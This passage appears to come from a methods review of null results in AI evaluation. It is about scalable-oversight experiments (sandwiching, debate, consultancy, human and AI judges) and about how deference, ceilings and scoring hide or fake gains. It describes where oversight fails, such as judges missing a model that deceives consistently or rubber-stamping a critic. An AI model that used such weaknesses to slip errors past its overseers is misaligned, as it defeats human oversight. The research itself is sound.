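| Most apparent errors disappear when people check the key and the grader | Label ceiling |
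| A positive control of the right size also shows no gain | The test is not sensitive enough, because of its scoring, headroom or sample size |
| The interval still includes a gain that would matter | Too little power |
| The structure helps on independently chosen harder questions, but the original test had few real errors | Measurement ceiling on the original test |
| The pass rate stays flat, but graded or repeated-try scores improve | Measurement ceiling in the pass/fail score |
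| Many more answers change in both directions than between two baseline runs | Gains cancelled by losses |
| The full model has headroom and does not gain, but a restricted or weaker model does | Intervention ceiling, probably because the full model already does the work |
| No model gains, although a positive control works | The structure is useless for this task, or the models do not follow it |
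| The structure helps, but no more than a control with equal computation | Extra computation, not the structure |

### One null result from start to finish

In the opening example, correcting the answer key leaves the strong model with four real errors, too few for even a perfect template to produce a significant gain.

The team therefore writes 1,200 harder questions with more premises, and experts check the answers. It selects questions by their number of premises, not by whether the model gets them wrong. The strong model scores 80% on them. The team decides in advance that the template is worth using if it removes a quarter of the errors, a gain of five points.

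As a positive control, the team supplies a useful intermediate result on a random half of the questions. This raises the score by five points, a clearly significant gain, so the new test can detect an effect of the size that matters.

The answers are either right or wrong, so the team can't use a graded score. Instead, the model attempts each question four times in each condition. The template raises average accuracy from 80.0% to 80.4%, with a 90% interval from −0.3 to 1.1 points. The share of questions that the model gets right all four times rises from 72.0% to 72.3%, a change that could also be due to chance. The interval rules out a five-point gain, so the team doesn't need to add questions.

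A run with the template and a baseline run without it differ on 120 questions, but two baseline runs differ on 110. Nearly all of the changes are therefore ordinary variation in the model's answers, rather than large gains and losses from the template cancelling out.

Next, the team switches off the model's built-in reasoning, and its score falls to 62%. The template raises it to 72%. A control prompt that makes the model write the same amount of irrelevant text raises it to only 64%, so most of the template's gain comes from its content. The team also reads the full model's answers without the template and finds that it already lists the premises and checks its results on most questions.

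Removing the original test's measurement ceiling revealed an intervention ceiling. The template adds almost nothing on these questions when the strong model's reasoning is on, because the model already reasons that way. The team can drop the template in that case and keep it for the weak model, and for the strong model when its reasoning is switched off to save money.

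## Testing oversight protocols with human judges

An oversight protocol changes how a judge decides whether to believe a model's answer, whereas a reasoning template changes how the model produces it. If the model is usually right, a judge who accepts every answer will score well without doing any oversight. Accepting everything is therefore a hard baseline to beat in experiments with human judges, even when the judges' scores leave plenty of room for improvement.

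### Sandwiching

Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which the model's ability falls between that of ordinary people and experts, an arrangement called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated it in 2019.

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants talked to a language model before answering questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories. On QuALITY, a five-minute limit kept them from reading each story in full. On both tests, participants with the model's help outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. The assisted participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, strategies that Bowman and colleagues suggested contributed to the result.

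### Judges who knew things the model did not

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less encouraging explanation for part of this success in *Confirmation bias*, a shorter version of which was published at the AAAI conference as *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages participants sent. In the MMLU conversations, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all.

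Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can beat both the person and the model even if nobody ever detects an error in what the model writes. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model gets 65% right, and is no better or worse on the questions the judge knows. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 65% = 79%. If the judge knows a share k of the answers and the model's accuracy is m, the advantage over the model alone is

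advantage = k(1 − m)

In this example, the judge adds 14 points. The same judge would add only two points to a model that gets 95% right, and nothing to a model that already knows everything the judge knows. A positive result from 2022 could therefore shrink or disappear as models improve, even if the judges are no worse at oversight.

The transcripts don't prove that this happened. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so long conversations would be correlated with wrong answers even if asking questions helped. The pattern was also absent from QuALITY, where participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they were right or wrong. Few could have known the contents of a story they had no time to read, so something other than prior knowledge must explain their success there.

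### Study 1: arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which judges' own knowledge would matter less. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The judges could question gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for as long as they liked, and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each judge's four questions.

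Half of the judges first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, much like a single-round debate. The researchers hoped that considering both sides would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

The judges were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% of the time afterwards (95% interval 68% to 74%). Consulting the model clearly helped them, but their accuracy was still slightly below the model's own 75%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). They would have scored four points more by accepting every answer the model gave.

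The arguments made no significant difference to how much the judges' accuracy improved (p = 0.43). Judges who read the arguments finished at 73%, and those who didn't finished at 69%. Only the judges who didn't read them were significantly less accurate than the model, but that doesn't show that the two groups differed. The published intervals imply a difference of four points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +10. This null result has low power, since the data are compatible with a gain that would have put judges well above the model.

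The preregistered test may also have had less power than a comparison of final scores. It measured each group's improvement over its initial guesses, which were little better than coin tosses, so including them added noise.

### How an average hides an effect on the model's errors

Recchia and colleagues found that, on the questions the model had got wrong, judges who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so the finding needs replication. But it is compatible with the null result for overall accuracy, because only a quarter of the questions could show the effect.

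Suppose the arguments raised accuracy from 26% to 49% on the questions the model got wrong and changed nothing on the others. With 96 judges in each group, each answering one question the model got wrong, the 23-point gain has a standard error of about 6.8 points, so it is 3.4 standard errors from zero (p < 0.001). Averaged over each judge's four questions, the gain shrinks to 5.75 points. Having four times as many answers reduces the standard error only to about 3.3 points, so the gain is 1.8 standard errors from zero and no longer significant.

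If a protocol affects a share f of the questions, including the unaffected ones multiplies the gain by f and the standard error by roughly √f. The test statistic is therefore multiplied by roughly √f. If the protocol affects a quarter of the questions, the statistic halves, and the experiment would need about four times as many judgements to recover the lost power. With a model that is wrong on one question in 20, it would need about 20 times as many.

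It is less clear whether the arguments helped by making judges better at telling good answers from bad ones or simply by making them more sceptical. Judges who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, and a preregistered test of whether they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones found no significant effect (p = 0.48). General scepticism should lower accuracy where the model is right, but Recchia and colleagues found no such loss. Using AI judges, Kenton and colleagues also saw a benefit where the overseen model was wrong, but they saw a loss where it was right.

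The arguments also made the judges' stated probabilities worse. The Brier score, which measures how far they are from the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = 0.006). Judges without the arguments trusted the model more confidently, which usually improved their scores because the model was right three times out of four. The arguments therefore look helpful, useless or harmful depending on the measure.

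### What judges gained and lost by disagreeing

The gain formula applies to oversight if the model's accuracy is the baseline and the judge is the added structure. The rescue rate is then the share of the model's errors on which the judge reaches the right answer, and the harm rate is the share of the model's right answers on which the judge does not. The 192 judges in Study 1 gave 768 answers, of which 71% were right. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, and the rest of the table follows from these figures.

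| | Model right (576) | Model wrong (192) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who always accept the model's answer | 576 | 0 | 75% |
| Judges in Study 1 | about 473 | 72 | 71% |

The rescue rate was 37.5% and the harm rate about 18%. When the model is right 75% of the time, a judge breaks even if the rescue rate is three times the harm rate, but here it was only about twice the harm rate. The judges were still better than chance at choosing when to disagree. Of roughly 175 disagreements that changed the score, 72 (41%) were improvements, whereas judges who disagreed at random would have been right 25% of the time.

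Some of the rescues had little to do with oversight. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one in earlier testing. In another 12, the judge had clicked the wrong option by mistake, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, judges caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that deceives consistently, or one whose mistaken beliefs don't contradict each other.

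### Study 2: research guidelines

The judges in Study 1 may simply have had too little time and too few sources. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they read an answer with reasons from gpt-4-0613, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. The model was right on 36 of the 48.

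The control group had only this answer and the web, so its setup was a form of open consultancy. The other group also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the model suggested looking up the exact meanings of the verbs for crying and screaming.

The group with the research questions scored 73% on average and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of about eight points, or four more right answers out of 48. A null result from a study with that much planned power is already more useful than most, but the interval is more informative. Individual scores had standard deviations of 6 and 4 points. With about 53 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

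√(6²/53 + 4²/53) = 1.0 point

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to +1 points. It excludes the eight-point gain that the researchers were looking for, and even a gain of two points. A one-point gain, at the upper end of the interval, would remove only about 4% of the control group's errors. An equivalence test with a margin of four points, half the planned effect, would have succeeded.

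Scores on the test also had room to rise. Ten other people answered the same questions using only the web, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The average of the ten was 73%. They were not part of the randomised experiment, and the group was too small to give a reliable average, but the top two scores show that non-experts could score above 75% on these questions.

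Everyone answered the same 48 questions, so the narrow interval shows how much the result might vary with other people but not with other questions. Adding participants would not fix this. The model made only 12 errors in the set, and research questions of this kind might be more useful for a different 12 errors.

### Why the research questions did not help

The evidence points to weaknesses in both the research questions and how people used them. For each of the model's 12 errors, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, the experts approved 39% of the questions, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. A null result for this guidance doesn't show that better guidance would fail.

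The other weakness is confirmation bias. After searching the web, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of contradicting evidence as a reason to believe the model. One participant followed every suggested question, found nothing that disputed the answer and concluded that it must be right. Checking claims one at a time will tend to produce this result when the model's claims are mostly accurate and only the conclusion is wrong.

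Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their research had some value. But the research questions did not widen this gap. Participants given the questions moved less towards the model's answer than the control group when it was right, and equally far when it was wrong. Unlike the arguments in Study 1, the questions did not significantly improve accuracy when the model was wrong.

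One of the preregistered analyses suggests that the research questions did slight harm, because confidence in the correct answer rose less in the group that had them (p = 0.010). A simpler comparison of the participants' average changes gave p = 0.09. The first analysis allowed participants to differ in their starting confidence but not in how much their confidence changed, so its p-value is probably too low.

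### The two waves

The researchers recruited participants in two waves and changed the instructions and the pay between them. In Wave 1, people earned a fixed amount per question, and those who finished early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking more of the model's claims. In Wave 2, participants could stop when further research seemed pointless or continue for longer, and they earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

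| | Participants | With research questions | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 67 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Wave 2 | 39 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both | 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The difference between the waves is too uncertain to conclude that the research questions did harm until the bonus made people work harder. One wave's result was significant and the other's was not, but that does not make the difference between them significant. The effect was about three points more favourable in Wave 2, which is 1.4 standard errors if each wave was split evenly (a standard error of about 2.2 points). Working back from the published p-values, which avoids some rounding, gives about 1.8 standard errors, still short of significance. The combined result is safer to use, also because the researchers did not assign people to waves at random and the analysis by wave was exploratory.

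### How deference fixes the judge's score

A judge who always accepts the model's answer scores exactly what the model scores, whatever protocol the researchers add. Partial deference has a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose a judge accepts a share d of the model's answers without any real check and is right on a share q of the others. If the model is right equally often in both cases, the judge's accuracy is

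accuracy = dm + (1 − d)q

If a model is right on 75% of questions, a judge who defers to it on 80% of them and gets 65% of the others right scores 73%. A protocol that raises the judge's own accuracy, q, by ten points is a large improvement in independent judgement, but it raises the total by only two points. A protocol that instead persuades the judge to defer on only half of the questions lowers the total to 70%, because the judge's own verdicts are still less accurate than the model's. Encouraging judges to think for themselves can therefore look like a failure until their own verdicts become accurate enough.

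The small spread of scores in Study 2 suggests that deference was common. If everyone had accepted every answer, everyone would have scored 75%, with a standard deviation of zero. The actual standard deviation was 4 points in the control group and 6 in the group with research questions, compared with 12 among the ten people who never saw the model's answers. The small spread also made the interval narrow, but if it arose because people deferred, there was less independent judgement for the research questions to improve. The result is therefore good evidence that this guidance does not help people who have already seen the model's answer, but weaker evidence about people who have not.

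Beating deference becomes harder as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, judges with the same rescue and harm rates as in Study 1 would score about 80%, 15 points below the model. In practice they would probably score higher, but only because they would trust the model more and disagree with it less often.

A protocol is still only worth using if judges answer more accurately with it than they would by accepting whatever the model produces. Judges who always defer match the model's score while catching none of its errors, so a matching score is not evidence of oversight. They would approve even deliberate errors. Researchers therefore have to report judges' accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong as well as their overall accuracy.

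### Human–AI teams outside oversight research

The difficulty extends beyond these two experiments. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, the teams did significantly worse on average. They tended to do worse than the better of the two when making decisions, but better when creating something.

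The finding most relevant to oversight is that the combination usually beat both people and the AI system alone when the people were better, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Scalable oversight by definition deals with the second case, and a judge's verdict is a decision, so we should expect a human judge to add nothing to a stronger model's accuracy.

The meta-analysis found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. This null result could mean that newer systems were better partners, but it may also reflect the smaller number of experiments in this subset.

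### Debate and the choice of baseline

Human judges have done better in experiments on debate, although most of those experiments used a weaker baseline. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate outperformed consultancy, in which a consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Deferring to the consultant therefore gives a score of 50%, compared with 75% for deferring to the model in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. The result doesn't show that debate would outperform a model that gives the answer it favours. The judges also began without strong opinions, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome confirmation bias.

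In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people stated their beliefs before judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one side. Among people whose beliefs matched the mainstream view, debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5. An adviser arguing for a falsehood can apparently talk people out of a correct belief, and an opponent makes that harder.

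In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, as topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about them. This left ample room for improvement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy with the same model, accuracy was roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

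Debate clearly improved on the judges' initial beliefs, but its advantage over consultancy is less certain than it looks when the two results are placed side by side. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and the changes differ by about 19 points. If judges changed their minds about equally often in both conditions, that difference is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

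The same experiment contains a null result that Carro and colleagues interpret too favourably. They asked another group of judges about a claim related to the one debated, and report that the benefit transferred. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 89 judges, which is far too small to distinguish complete transfer from none.

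The result also doesn't show that reading a debate works better than accepting the model's own answer. The judges finished at 58%. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have scored much higher if asked directly which claim was true, so a judge who accepted its answer might have outperformed one who read the debate. Carro and colleagues had to instruct the debaters to keep to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same answer. Accepting the model's answer wouldn't help if the model had a reason to lie, which is the case debate is designed for, but an experiment should report the scores for both methods.

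When their paper appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Even their own version of that baseline was mild compared with the original proposal on the Alignment Forum, in which developers also train the model to make its chosen answer convincing. That training should make deference more tempting and errors harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple protocols, and that their null results are little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several turns. Recchia has since co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

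### Designing a trial around the model's errors

In Study 1, judges' accuracy on the model's errors was 37.5%. Suppose a larger trial tests a protocol that raises this to 52.5% and doesn't change their accuracy when the model is right. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group. If the model is right 75% of the time, each group needs about 680 judgements in total to include that many. A trial that compared only overall accuracy would need about 2,200 per group. These figures assume that judgements are independent, so a trial in which each person answers many questions would need more.

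Before collecting data, the researchers should choose accuracy on the model's errors as a main outcome, but not the only one. A protocol that made judges reject every answer would catch all the model's errors but also reject all its correct answers. With accuracy rates for both wrong and correct answers, readers can calculate the protocol's effect for a model that is wrong more or less often, as long as judges would trust that model to the same degree.

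Including more of the model's errors reduces the number of judgements needed. If half of the answers are wrong, each group needs only about 340. Consultancy experiments usually work this way, and the design gives equal statistical power for right and wrong answers. However, judges would then have no reason to defer to the model unless they had false information about how often it is right. Recchia and colleagues wanted to study judges with a good reason to trust the model, so they kept its accuracy at 75% and told people that it was right most of the time.

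Hiding the model's answer may not solve the problem in real use. Someone judging whether a powerful model is honest about its own goals can guess what it would claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. To test whether a protocol withstands it, they suggest showing judges the model's usual answer before the protocol starts. If a debate helps neutral judges but not these judges, neither harder questions nor a larger sample could remove that limit.

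## Testing debate with AI judges

Many experiments on debate use an AI model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. AI judges are cheap enough that researchers can repeat an experiment on many tasks, and they can vary the judge's ability by swapping in another model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had four models judge debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the strongest judge.

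On three tasks, only the debaters could read the article that the questions were about. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone. But the debaters quoted passages that the judge could not otherwise see, which gave debate an advantage that had little to do with argument. Judges were even more accurate when they could read the article themselves.

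On five other text tasks, where judges and debaters had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and lowered the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the strongest. This suggests that debate may help only judges of intermediate ability, although one p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence.

### Debate on nearly solved tasks

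In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. Their debaters wrote their own solutions instead of defending assigned answers, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether each solution was right. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. In the baseline, called consultancy, a model argued for its own solution and no opponent replied. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, which contains programming problems, and ARC-AGI, which contains puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

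Across 16 combinations of task, model family and format, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without any arguments.

Elasky and Nakasako attribute part of this to saturation. In the GPT-5 experiments, both proposed solutions were right in 82% of coding rounds, compared with 44% on ARC-AGI. A judge that approves everything is therefore fully right in 82% of coding rounds, and debate can improve on it only in the other 18%. Debate outperformed consultancy once, on ARC-AGI, in a format where the debaters picked the best of four candidate speeches. The judge scored 80.1% after debate and 75.0% after consultancy.

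But a ceiling effect can only hide a benefit, and debate made the judge less accurate. In the coding rounds with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. These are shares of only the wrong solutions, so they don't depend on how many solutions were right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without arguments, and 76% of those changes lowered accuracy, for a net loss of at least 11 points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge reads two confident debaters answering each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right.

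The coding figures, however, depend on the quality of the tests. Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 original tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208, and repairing them raised the judge's accuracy by 20–25 points. A later review flagged flaws in 646 of the original tasks, so the first repair probably missed many. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. If a judge understood the instructions and approved code that returned ten dates, that counted as a false approval.

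In their later preprint, Elasky and colleagues attribute the 90% figure to flaws of this kind rather than to debate itself. That is possible, because if debate helped the judge recognise correct code, the judge would approve more of the code that broken tests had rejected, and those approvals would be counted as false. Rerunning the February debates on the repaired tasks would settle the question. Broken tests can't explain the results on ARC-AGI, where a solution is right only if it matches a grid exactly. With one GPT-5-mini solution and ordinary speeches, the judge scored 72.6% there after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Verdict accuracy was also higher with consultancy on the hardest questions, where saturation was least likely.

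### Harder tasks and cleaner labels

For a second round in May and June 2026, the team dropped BigCodeBench and two other benchmarks because of problems with their labels. It also dropped four that its models had saturated, including ARC-AGI, the harder task in February. The replacements were CodeContests+ (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) and three collections of difficult mathematics problems.

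*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a baseline, open consultancy, for eight pairings of models and tasks. In debate, one model proposed a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, chose whether to agree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The table shows debate's advantage over open consultancy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

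| Task | Debater / judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |
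| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |

Debate helped in five pairings and had no significant effect in three. (The post's summary counts only two without an effect, and the preprint covers only the five pairings on code and logic.) All five gains remain significant after correction for eight comparisons.

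The gpt-oss judge still got about 18% of its verdicts wrong after consultancy, so a ceiling effect does not explain the null results on code. The interval includes gains of up to 3.1 points from debate, which would remove about a sixth of those errors, so debate could still have a modest benefit for this pair.

On code, the larger Qwen pair gained 6.3 points more than the gpt-oss pair, a difference of about four standard errors. On maths, the larger Qwen pair gained significantly and the smaller Qwen pair did not, but the two effects differ by only 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.3. The maths results therefore don't show that debate works for one Qwen pair and not the other.

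The second round used harder tasks and better labels than the February round, but the team also changed the models and the main score and dropped the format with two competing solutions. Comparing the rounds therefore doesn't show whether saturation hid a benefit of debate in February. Within the second round, saturation predicts the results poorly. On code, debate helped only the pair whose debater already solved the most problems (73.7%, compared with 67.7% for gpt-oss-120B and 65.2% for Qwen3.5-35B). A direct test of saturation would use the same models and format on easy and hard problems from one well-checked benchmark.

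### The dispute over macro-F1

The team's main score in the second round was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for two classes, right solutions and wrong solutions. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in it, divided by the sum of the number it puts there and the number that belong there.

The team chose macro-F1 because accuracy overrates a judge that approves every answer. If the model answers 60.8% of questions correctly, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

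A debate researcher objected in the comments that macro-F1 has its own bias, because it favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the verdicts are random. If half of the solutions are right, a judge that approves 50% of all solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random has about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve, so it could score worse than debate for this reason alone.

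In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how large this bias could be. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that approved solutions at random at these rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, whereas the actual gap was 14 points.

They also used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, which here is the share of right solutions the judge approves minus the share of wrong solutions it approves. Random verdicts therefore score zero at any approval rate. Debate's advantage in J was significant in all five pairings where macro-F1 had shown a gain. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the last column of the table gives the same information. The objection doesn't overturn these five results, though it is a good reason not to rely on macro-F1 alone.

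The size of the benefit still depends on the score used. For the larger Qwen pair on code, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. The published error rates imply that the judge approved about 95% of correct solutions under both protocols, but its approval of incorrect ones fell from about 61% to 33%. This improvement had less effect on plain accuracy because only 26% of the solutions were incorrect, whereas balanced accuracy gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

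### Judges that are too weak or too strong

A rough formula helps explain why debate improves some judges and not others:

gain ≈ u(c − j)

Here, j is the judge's score when it sees only the solution, c is the critic's score at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and u is the fraction of the critic's advantage, c − j, that the judge gains. If the judge is too weak to follow or check the critic's argument, u is near zero. If the judge is as good as the critic, c − j is zero, so there is nothing to gain. Debate should therefore help most when the judge's ability is between these two limits.

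The result for the larger Qwen pair on code fits this well. The critic's macro-F1, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.86, and the judge's was 0.66 when it saw only the solution, a gap of about 20 points. Reading the critic's opening argument raised the judge's score by 18.5 points, and later rebuttals produced no measurable further gain.

To test the upper limit, Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. They also tried a simpler prompt that did not tell the judge to distrust the proposer or work through its own check.

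| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Debate's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate's advantage shrank because the judge did better without debate, while the score after debate hardly changed. That score was still 16 points below the maximum macro-F1, which points to an intervention ceiling set by the critic's ability. The table also shows that debate's advantage depends heavily on the baseline, since about half of the original 14-point advantage disappeared when the smaller judge received a prompt better suited to consultancy.

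The lower limit is harder to isolate. The share of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution for itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. (An AI model labelled these transcripts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.) In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

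On code, though, the critics in the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs were not clearly better than their judges either, so the formula predicts a null result for both pairs, however carefully the judges check. Debate did help the gpt-oss judge on maths, so whether a judge is strong enough can depend on the task.

Weak judges can also lose accuracy. When Carro and colleagues showed their debates to small open models, the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

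The results for larger judges show how a high starting score can produce a null result. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.9% to 96.0% (p = 0.16). The percentages fit 198 verdicts per model, so GPT-5.2's errors fell from 30 to 19 and Gemini's from 14 to 8. Debate removed 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 43% of Gemini's, but only GPT-5.2's reduction was statistically significant, because Gemini made fewer errors without debate.

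Headroom does not explain every difference between these judges. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85.3%, almost level with GPT-5.2, and fell to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Its change differs from GPT-5.2's by roughly 2.7 standard errors.

Carro and colleagues also artificially created room for improvement by telling half of the judges to hold false beliefs about the topic, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had stayed at about 92% in the ordinary test, gained ten points. GPT-5.2's gain shrank to one point because the judges with false beliefs became even less accurate after the debate. Lowering the baseline doesn't always reveal a hidden gain, perhaps because telling a judge to believe something also makes it less responsive to contrary arguments.

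### Copying the critic

On code and logic, every judge in the second round did better than one that approved every solution, unlike the human judges who could have scored higher by deferring to the model. But a judge in a debate can also defer to the critic, and in the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, doing so would have worked about as well. The critic's own verdicts were right 89%, 91% and 78% of the time, compared with 88%, 92% and 81% for the judge's.

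Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from this kind of rubber-stamping, although their transcript review found that these judges usually checked the solutions they classified correctly. Both can be true, because a judge may check arguments but rarely overrule them. The critic had no incentive to mislead, so the gains show that a strong model can help a weaker one by checking the work of another copy of itself, but not that the judge would notice if the critic lied.

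In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol that gives the judge even less to do. Two expert models that disagree about a question look for the premise or step their answers depend on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the exchange and decides. On 620 difficult exam questions, judges averaged 62.1% with this protocol and 49.2% with debate.

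Jiang and colleagues compared judges of three strengths using one pair of experts. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a debate themselves. That fits the lower limit, but the evidence is weak. If the protocols led to different verdicts on 40% of the 367 questions, each difference would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so either loss could be due to chance.

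The experts also determined the protocol's score almost entirely, with little influence from the judge. They ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, adopted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Always siding with the better expert in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, higher than either protocol.

Debate was an easy baseline to beat here. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. This filter also removed the questions on which both experts gave the same wrong answer, which are the most dangerous for a protocol that relies on agreement.

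### Performance gap recovered

Researchers sometimes summarise a protocol's benefit as the performance gap recovered, a measure that *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues (2024). For an oversight protocol, it is

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − judge's accuracy alone) / (strong model's accuracy − judge's accuracy alone)

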